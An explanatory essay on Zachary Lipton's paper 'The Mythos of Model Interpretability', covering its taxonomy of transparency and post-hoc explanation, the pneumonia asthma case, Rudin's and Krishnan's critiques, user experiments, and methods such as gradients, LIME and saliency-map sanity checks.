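# Zachary Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" and its critique of interpretability research

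## What problem did Lipton find in claims that a model is "interpretable"?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at a workshop in 2016 and published the final version in 2018. The paper is about machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in the field often call a model "interpretable", meaning roughly that people can understand it. Lipton argued that the word had no agreed meaning, and that papers that used it without saying which property they meant often made no testable claim.

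The paper deals mostly with supervised learning, which means training a model on examples paired with correct answers so that it can predict the answers for new examples. A bank, for instance, might train a model on past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. The simplest kind is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, with a further transformation between layers, and may contain millions of weights that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. People therefore often complain that neural networks are "black boxes", meaning that anyone can see what goes in and what comes out but can't reason about what happens inside.

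### From blog post to magazine article

Lipton first criticized the contrast between "black box" neural networks and interpretable linear models in April 2015, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post for the data-science website KDnuggets, he reported that a Google search for "neural network black box" gave 2,410,000 results. The same search for logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability, gave 600,000, and most of those pages mentioned it only as the interpretable alternative. Lipton doubted that large linear models were interpretable. He also made an argument that the later paper builds on. Anyone can measure the accuracy of any model, however opaque, yet people call only some models interpretable, so they must mean something other than accuracy.

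The post grew into a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, which Lipton revised in March 2017. *ACM Queue*, a magazine for working programmers, published a reworked version in its May–June 2018 issue, and *Communications of the ACM* ran it later that year. People cite all of these as one paper, but the texts differ. For the 2018 version, Lipton wrote a new introduction, added the complaint that nobody has a standard for when a verbal or visual explanation is correct, and dropped a closing section that had stated his main criticism most bluntly. In the new introduction, he writes that predictive models "are not capable of reasoning at all". That was fair to the classifiers and risk scores of 2018, but it is no longer true of the best AI systems. Little else in the paper depends on this claim.

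### The argument and its gap

Lipton observes that many papers present an algorithm as interpretable, but few say what that means or why it is useful. He considers two explanations. Researchers may share a definition that nobody has written down, or the term may be ill-defined, in which case claims to have built an interpretable model have a "quasi-scientific character". To decide, he examines why researchers say they want interpretability and what methods they propose for achieving it. The motives and methods both vary and sometimes conflict, and he concludes that the word covers several distinct ideas.

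Kodratoff had already called interpretability ill-defined in 1994, before Lipton, and had appealed to academia and industry for objective definitions of comprehensibility. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) recounts this appeal and adds that not much had changed since.

The variety of motives and methods is weaker evidence than it looks that "interpretability" means several things, though. People buy thermometers to cook, to brew beer and to nurse sick children, and "temperature" means the same thing each time. A mercury column and an infrared sensor also measure the same quantity by different methods. Something that counts as interpretable by one standard but not by another would settle the matter, and Lipton does have such an example in people. A person can usually give reasons for a decision, but nobody can follow the workings of the brain that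 made it.

A word with several meanings can still be useful. "Fit" means one thing to a surgeon and another to a running coach, and context normally makes the meaning clear. Lipton's two options leave out the possibility that each paper uses "interpretable" in a clear sense, but one that differs from paper to paper. Some papers plainly do use a clear sense. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which Lipton cites, Caruana, Lou and colleagues called their models intelligible because a reader can look at each input's contribution separately, and one can check whether a model has that property. Lipton doesn't count how many papers fail to name a property. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a bare claim of interpretability cannot be tested until its author says which property is meant. His own advice fits that conclusion, since he asks researchers to settle on a definition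 without asking them to give up the word.

### What accuracy leaves out

People usually judge a supervised model by counting how often it is right on examples set aside during training. This score needs only the predictions and the correct answers, so Lipton infers that people who also want an interpretation care about something the score leaves out. He imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might label every orange thing a basketball and still do very well on held-out photographs from the same set. Designers can't always fix the score by adding what is missing. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximise.

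This mismatch thesis is the most useful idea in the paper because it turns a vague demand into an answerable question about what the accuracy score leaves out in a given case. It also explains why the demand for interpretation is strongest in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where the training data and the real task differ most. The thesis may not account for every such demand, since some may come from mere unease with a new method, and Lipton himself warns against giving up predictive power as a concession to institutional prejudice.

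Lipton lists five desiderata, or goals people hope interpretability will serve. The first is trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a high enough accuracy score should be enough to justify it, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with a model or being willing to give it control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help decide where to send police. One might trust it to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data or its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods.

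Researchers also often hope to learn about causality from supervised models, though these models pick up associations. A simple regression might show a strong link between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. An unobserved factor could always cause both, so Lipton expects such models to provide only hypotheses for scientists to test.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. One of Lipton's examples is credit scoring. FICO, the American scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Yet borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. The 2017 text says that such tricks "do not fundamentally change" a person's ability to repay. The 2018 text says that they "may fundamentally change" it, which is almost certainly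 an editing slip, because the argument works only with the first wording. If the tricks made people better at repaying, the higher scores would be correct and nobody would be gaming the system. Contrary to a common hope, choosing a model people could read did not protect FICO from manipulation, because borrowers who know what goes into a score can use that knowledge to game it.

Lipton treats the other two goals, informativeness and fair and ethical decision-making, more briefly. An informative model provides a human decision-maker with useful information beyond its prediction, as when a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar past cases. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whether to release or detain people, and an accuracy score does little to show that such predictions do not discriminate by race.

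### The asthma rule

Lipton briefly describes another example of failed transfer, now a standard story in the field, which Caruana and colleagues tell more fully. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks performed best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients.

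The reason came from a different, less accurate system that produced written rules. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, but any doctor would know that it was dangerous to use as a guide to admission. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. No accuracy test on the same records could have caught this, because the patients in the test set had received the same care.

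The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma error because the rule learner had, though nobody found the error in the network itself. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar errors they could not see. Perhaps pregnant women also got prompt, aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to send them home. So the team used logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

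The worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier and better care. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

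The case strongly supports the mismatch thesis but offers less support for the black-box complaint. Opacity did not cause the error, since the rules, the linear model and (presumably) the network all learned it from the same data. A readable model helped people notice the error if they already knew enough medicine to see that the rule was wrong.

### Explanations that people can contest

The 2017 text made a demand about fairness that Lipton cut in 2018. Commentators had described the European Union's new data-protection regulation as granting a "right to explanation", and the regulation also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton concluded that a useful explanation would have to rest on statements that could turn out false and give the person affected some way to challenge them and get the decision changed. He added that little published work on interpretability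 even addressed the matter. A chart showing that income and postcode mattered most to a loan decision would not meet Lipton's standard, because the applicant could not learn from it which fact about her the bank got wrong. The 2018 version keeps only a remark in the introduction about contesting a flawed premise.

EU law has since moved closer to Lipton's view. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check, that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court held that providing a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role of a high-risk AI system in certain decisions.

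### Krishnan's case against the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan asks why, if interpretability is only a means to these goals, researchers don't pursue the goals directly. She agrees with Lipton that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and adds that without an account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. Lipton's advice to choose a definition avoids that difficulty, but the property a researcher picks may have little to do with what anybody wanted. Krishnan also argues that the focus on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself, and that discussion should be about the ends where possible.

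Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, considers the goals Krishnan discusses one at a time. Krishnan argues that a model's track record can justify relying on it, since on some respected theories of knowledge a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone understands the process. Discrimination can be detected by examining outcomes and training data. When a model and a human expert disagree, it helps to know which indicators each used, and tests can reveal this without anyone following the model's steps. Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination but disputes the others. A doctor has to decide about a particular patient, while a track record covers cases in general. Software can flag the patient as unusual, but that doesn't show whether the model handled the unusual features sensibly.

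The best short reply comes from Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*. They suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money in daily life. One can describe everything that money buys without mentioning money, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody should bother earning any. The pneumonia project illustrates the point. Krishnan's approach works when people can list in advance what might go wrong and design a test for each item. The hospital team could not do that, but by reading the model they came across a problem nobody had listed. However, if Lipton is right that interpretability, unlike money, is several different things, the reply can defend only some particular property, such as being able to see the effect of each input separately.

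Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue more modestly in *What is Interpretability?* that other solutions may well exist, but that this is no reason to stop trying to define the term, particularly when people keep confusing it with related terms. Krishnan leaves room for this, since her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*). More recently, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and contestability need an understanding of why a decision is correct more than they need transparency.

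### What would the doctor accept?

Lipton next asked who wanted interpretability. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), a short paper for a symposium on interpretable machine learning, takes its title from the stock argument that a neural network may be right about a patient's cancer, but doctors will insist on knowing why. Lipton replies that hardly anyone in machine learning had asked doctors what they would accept. Some of what people want may also be beyond any interpretability method. If they want the system that decides on their loan to understand what a loan is, no technique for interpreting a supervised model will satisfy them. He also notes that critics blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all supervised models share, such as relying on accidental correlations. The asthma weight in the logistic regression is an example.

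Lipton also answers sceptics who say that humans cannot explain their decisions either, so nobody should ask machines to do so. He replies that every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected that to lead to a trip to California. He adds that it would be hard to find a sceptic who never asks other people for their reasons. He concedes that people lie and that their explanations can be incomplete. His reply works well for planned actions like submitting a paper, but it is less convincing for snap judgements, such as a radiologist's first impression of a scan, where people may come up with their reasons afterwards.

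Lipton did not survey any doctors, so the paper poses its question without answering it. *Explanation for Whom?* raises much the same question. A developer and a regulator can study the same chart of which inputs mattered and disagree about whether it explains anything.

### Two things people mean

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides the properties that researchers call interpretability into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means that a person can follow a model's whole calculation, make sense of its parts, or understand the procedure that trained it. A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a model after training, such as a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases, and it need not show how the model works. Lipton gives humans as an example of something that can offer post-hoc explanations without being transparent. A researcher can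 demonstrate directly that a model is transparent in a stated sense, but anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation has to state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose.

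## Is a simple model easier to understand than a neural network?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton says the answer depends on what has to be understood. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency: simulatability (for the whole model), decomposability (for its parts) and algorithmic transparency (for its training). A linear model, a decision tree and a neural network rank differently on each.

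### Three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A linear model with ten inputs is simulatable because it needs only ten multiplications and a sum. So is a short decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. Neural networks of the size people normally use are not simulatable, and neither is a linear model with 100,000 inputs.

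Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. People can often put each question in a decision tree into plain words, and they can read each weight in a linear model as the strength of the association between one input and the answer. In a neural network, the inputs may be meaningful, but the weights between layers usually aren't. None of the three models is decomposable if its inputs are anonymous codes or formulas too elaborate to put into words.

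Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove something about it. Lipton's example is the linear model, for which we can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on new datasets. (Strictly, this requires inputs that don't duplicate each other. If a dataset records height in both inches and centimetres, infinitely many pairs of weights give identical predictions.) The procedures that train neural networks work very well in practice, but Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

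Lipton doesn't apply this test to trees, which do worse on it than their reputation suggests. Standard programs build a tree one question at a time and don't check whether a different combination of questions would have been better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree. So a short tree may be the easiest of the three models to follow, but people understand the linear model's training best.

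### A million questions or 61 numbers

Simulatability can give two different rankings, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the calculation behind one prediction. Lipton suggests separating them because a decision tree's size can grow much faster than the time it takes to make a prediction.

A full binary decision tree of depth 20 has one question at the top, two below it, then four, and so on, for a total of 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 decision nodes. That is more than anyone could read, but each case follows a single path from top to bottom, so a prediction needs only 20 comparisons.

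A neural network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, which would fit on an index card. Each hidden unit has ten weights and a constant, and the output has five weights and a constant. One prediction takes 115 steps, consisting of 55 multiplications, 55 additions and 5 further transformations. The network is about 17,000 times smaller than the tree, but using it takes nearly six times as many steps.

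Which measure matters depends on who needs to understand the model. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of hundreds of conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts. A rejected applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her, while a regulator checking for unfair conditions has to read all of them. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured the length of the calculation. Participants worked through a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network by hand, and the researchers expected them to get slower and less accurate as the number of operations rose.

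Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but says that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range. At five seconds a step, the 61-parameter network takes less than ten minutes and a calculation of 10,000 steps takes 14 hours. Large networks still take too long, because multiplying by a billion weights at that pace would take about 158 years. So a neural network isn't necessarily hard to simulate, but hardly anybody complains about networks as small as the 61-parameter one. A linear model with the same ten inputs would be even easier to simulate, since it has only 11 parameters.

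### When a weight changes sign

Being able to read a weight doesn't guarantee reading it correctly. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model are fragile, and that the association between flu and vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
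|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk of flu in both age groups. But a linear regression with vaccination as its only input compares the overall flu rates and gives the vaccine a weight of 8.2 − 5.6 = +2.6 percentage points, wrongly suggesting that it causes flu. The weight is positive because most of the vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often.

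Once age is also an input, the regression compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people within each age group. The vaccine lowers risk by 10 points in the old group and by 1 point in the young group, but the model has only one weight for vaccination, so that weight is an average of the two effects. Each group counts in proportion to its size times its vaccinated share times its unvaccinated share. This product is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 160 for both groups, so they count equally and the weight is (−10 − 1) / 2 = −5.5.

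Both weights are calculated correctly. If all you know about someone is that they had the vaccine, +2.6 is the right adjustment to your estimate of their flu risk, though it would be a bad reason to refuse the vaccine. Even −5.5 isn't the benefit to anyone in the table, since the vaccine lowers the risk by 10 points for old people and 1 point for young people. The full model starts with a risk of 2.9%, subtracts 5.5 points if someone is vaccinated, and adds 13.5 points if they are old, so it predicts a flu risk of −2.6% for vaccinated young people.

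A weight in a linear model describes an association given the other inputs in the model, so a reader has to ask which inputs are missing. Rudin makes the related point that when inputs are correlated, linear models with very different weights can predict equally well.

### Linear models against deep ones

Lipton concludes that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks. Linear models have greater algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when their inputs are heavily engineered.

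Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, such as a patient's successive heart-rate readings. To reach high accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that people have engineered from such data, and these can be hard to understand. Lipton cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on clinical records, in which linear models came close to a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability. He concludes that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

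Lipton's argument is too generous to neural networks. By his definition, a model is decomposable only if its inputs, parameters and calculations all make sense. A network that reads raw heart rates has meaningful inputs, but its thousands of weights mean nothing to a doctor, so it isn't decomposable either. His conclusion still holds because he claims only that linear models are not "strictly" more interpretable than neural networks. One counterexample is enough to support that, such as a linear model too large for a person to simulate compared with a network small enough to simulate.

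Lipton also worries that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. Insisting on transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back better health care in the long term.

### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Rudin thinks people rarely have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. She agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" has no all-purpose definition. For tabular data, she usually calls a model interpretable if it has few enough terms for a person to take in together, which is close to Lipton's simulatability.

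Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. CORELS, a program she helped develop, produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules produce false alarms and missed arrests about as often as COMPAS does. Typing errors are also more likely on long forms. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

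However, experts designed COMPAS rather than producing it with machine learning, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against buying a secret formula, but it provides little evidence about what a neural network could add.

Rudin's other cases are more relevant. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and her team won a prize with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. She had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved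 the predictions significantly.

Rudin suggests a reason why simple, accurate models might be common. When data are limited, many different models may predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and hypothesizes that a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. This seems most plausible for outcomes like rearrest, which nobody can predict very well, and least plausible where complex models are far more accurate.

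Finding the simple model takes effort, and CORELS can give up some accuracy to keep the model simple. It minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for every rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's claim therefore has to be that the accuracy lost is usually small.

Images are harder, and Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead there. Her group gives a neural network an extra layer that compares parts of a photograph, such as a sparrow's head or throat, with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the originals. A person can follow the final sum, but the ordinary layers underneath still determine what counts as similar.

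Lipton and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a law would never require the loss of accuracy that Lipton warns about. They disagree on how often a gap in accuracy exists, and much of that depends on the inputs. Rudin's claim is mainly about data with "naturally meaningful features", while Lipton is concerned with cases where a linear model matches a black box's accuracy only by using features that nobody can make sense of. Both situations occur, and neither author counts how often. A loss of accuracy is also sometimes worth accepting, as the hospital team decided after finding the asthma rule.

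Rudin's remedy can't yet be applied to large language models, which generate text after training on enormous amounts of it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but acknowledge in *Position* (2026) that language models have no known version that is interpretable by design. A rule against black boxes that have equally good interpretable alternatives therefore can't exclude language models for now. The remedy still works for many of the decisions Rudin had in mind. For example, if a bank used a language model to score loan applications from a table of twenty numbers, it would be fair to ask whether a short list of rules would do as well.

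### What people do with a model they can see

Lipton and Rudin both make arguments about the properties of models, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people do with models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, they asked a total of 3,800 online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

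The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of the participants in each of these groups could see the model's weights. The remaining participants had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

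People who saw the small model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Simulatability would lead us to expect this, since the whole model was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights.

Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people shown the small visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the large hidden one (p = 0.5, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a difference). They would have done better to follow the model, because its predictions were more accurate on average than their own.

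The researchers also included two apartments that showed how the model overvalued bathrooms. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the small model priced it at $1,516,000. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the prediction. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it has no true price, but participants without a model also thought it was worth much less than the model predicted.

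The second experiment, with 750 new people, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones, and produced the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and then revised their estimates. This time visible weights did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange floor plans, and that pricing the apartments first had made people look at them properly.

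The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, using only the two-input model. Half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting it (p < 0.001 on both unusual apartments). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant on either apartment. It almost vanished on one (p = 0.996), but a smaller effect may have remained on the other (p = 0.101).

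In these experiments, seeing a small model's weights helped people simulate it but didn't improve their decisions, although people often expect the two to go together. It also sometimes kept them from noticing an obvious mistake. The experiments tested only amateurs pricing apartments with linear models, so they don't show that a neural network would have served people better. Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after noticing from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. Someone looking for a model's faults may get much more from its weights than someone estimating twelve prices.

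Newer experiments address related questions without repeating this one, and their results are mixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles, and those who saw plots of how a model used each input made smaller errors on average. This descriptive trend appeared whether or not they could adjust the model's predictions. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants who received more supposedly explanatory information trusted a severely biased model more and noticed its bias less. That information was mostly about training data and overall accuracy, and none of it explained how the model worked.

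In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one experiment with 200 participants, some of whom received explanations of an AI system's individual price judgements. When participants found the system more transparent, this directly made them less likely to abandon a correct answer for the system's wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both made them more likely to follow its mistakes.

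## Can an explanation produced after the fact be trusted?

A post-hoc explanation lets people learn something about an opaque model's predictions without replacing the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* counts this as an advantage because people don't have to give up accuracy. They still need to check whether the explanation is right, though.

### Four kinds of explanation

Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations into text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. His example of text is a system by Krening and colleagues in which one program learns to choose actions in a game and another learns to describe the strategy in words. The second program trains on human players' explanations, so it learns to produce the explanation a person would give, which may not be the reason the first program acted.

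Visualisations are meant to show what a model has learned in general. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered pictures to activate chosen units inside an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the training photographs included so many animals. A local explanation covers a single prediction. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that most affect the label. An explanation by example shows the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the current one, such as tumours that produced nearly the same values in a network's hidden units. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.

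Lipton warns that people who optimise explanations to please an audience may, intentionally or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Humans already give such explanations for their own decisions. Journalists and social scientists have found that when admissions officers credit decisions to "leadership" or "originality", these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

In 2018 Lipton added that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. Preference is a poor test because a true explanation may seem strange. A doctor rating explanations of the pneumonia rules might well have given "asthma lowers the risk" a low score, although the system had learned that rule.

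### Gradients and LIME

The usual saliency map is a gradient. Let x be the list of pixel values in a picture and S(x) the score that a network gives to a label such as "bird". The map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which has one number per pixel, showing how fast the score changes as that pixel changes and the others stay the same.

The importance a gradient assigns to each variable can depend on the input at which it is computed. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁). At the input (3, 0.1) the gradient is (0.1, 3), so x₂ looks thirty times as important as x₁. At (0.1, 3) the gradient is (3, 0.1) and the ranking reverses, even though the output is 0.3 in both cases. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but Lipton warns that in a neural network, moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

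LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a review, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Formally, the explanation of an input x is

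ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the model that needs explaining, G is a family of simple models, and g is a candidate from that family. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In practice it rules out any linear model that uses more than K words. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy, z is the version that f takes as input, and z′ is a version that people can read, a list with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original x grows, and σ sets how quickly.

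The choice of σ can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model scores how positive a two-word review is (the numbers are invented):

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| none | 0.5 |

If σ is so large that all four versions count equally, the best linear fit with a constant gives "not" a weight of +0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. If σ is so small that the empty review hardly counts, the weights become +0.7 and +0.4. "Bad" therefore appears irrelevant in the first explanation and strongly favourable in the second. Neither shows that the word lowers the score on its own but raises it after "not".

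For longer texts, LIME's explanations also depend on chance. Removing words from a review of 20 different words can produce over a million versions, so LIME draws a random sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes the explanations uncertain.

### Which other inputs?

In *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, a 2023 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Lipton and Henry Chai argue that this problem affects local explanations in general. The only thing to say about a black box at an exact input x is its output, f(x), so any further explanation has to describe its behaviour on other inputs. Someone has to choose which inputs to consider and how to summarise them, and the methods offer little justification for these choices.

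The choice is easy to see in integrated gradients, a popular alternative to the plain gradient. This method adds up gradients along a straight line from a "baseline" input, meant to represent the absence of any signal, to the real input. For f = x₁x₂ at (3, 0.1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the output of 0.3 equally between the two inputs. A baseline of (0, 0.1) gives all of it to x₁, and a baseline of (3, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Lipton and Chai point out that, for photographs, using a black image as the baseline produces a different explanation from using an image of random noise.

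This objection applies only partly to the plain gradient, which describes the inputs immediately around x and needs no baseline. The gradient still depends on units, because measuring a patient's height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the gradient for height by 100. The argument also applies only to explanations that relate inputs to outputs. Two networks can calculate the same output in different ways, and someone who examines their internal calculations can describe that difference without mentioning any other input.

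### The case for explaining after the fact

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near one input, which people can measure. They tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should list. LIME recovered over 90% of those words.

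Even a rough explanation can reveal a fault that an accuracy score does not show. A classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity scored 94.0% on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. It scored only 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of both classifiers to online workers without machine learning expertise, and most could pick the one that would do better in the real world.

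In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. However, the fault was very easy to see. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

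The best defence of post-hoc methods is that they suggest things to check. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) generally criticise these methods, which they say researchers keep proposing and then debunking. But they allow for uses like drug discovery, where an explanation picks out a promising stretch of a genome and a laboratory experiment tests it. A wrong explanation then wastes an experiment. This defence doesn't help a rejected loan applicant, who has no comparable way to test the explanation.

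### Does the picture depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when the model does. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so if saliency maps reflect what a network has learned, its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

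Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed.

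Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. After randomisation, people could still make out the bird in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a useless network's map for a good explanation.

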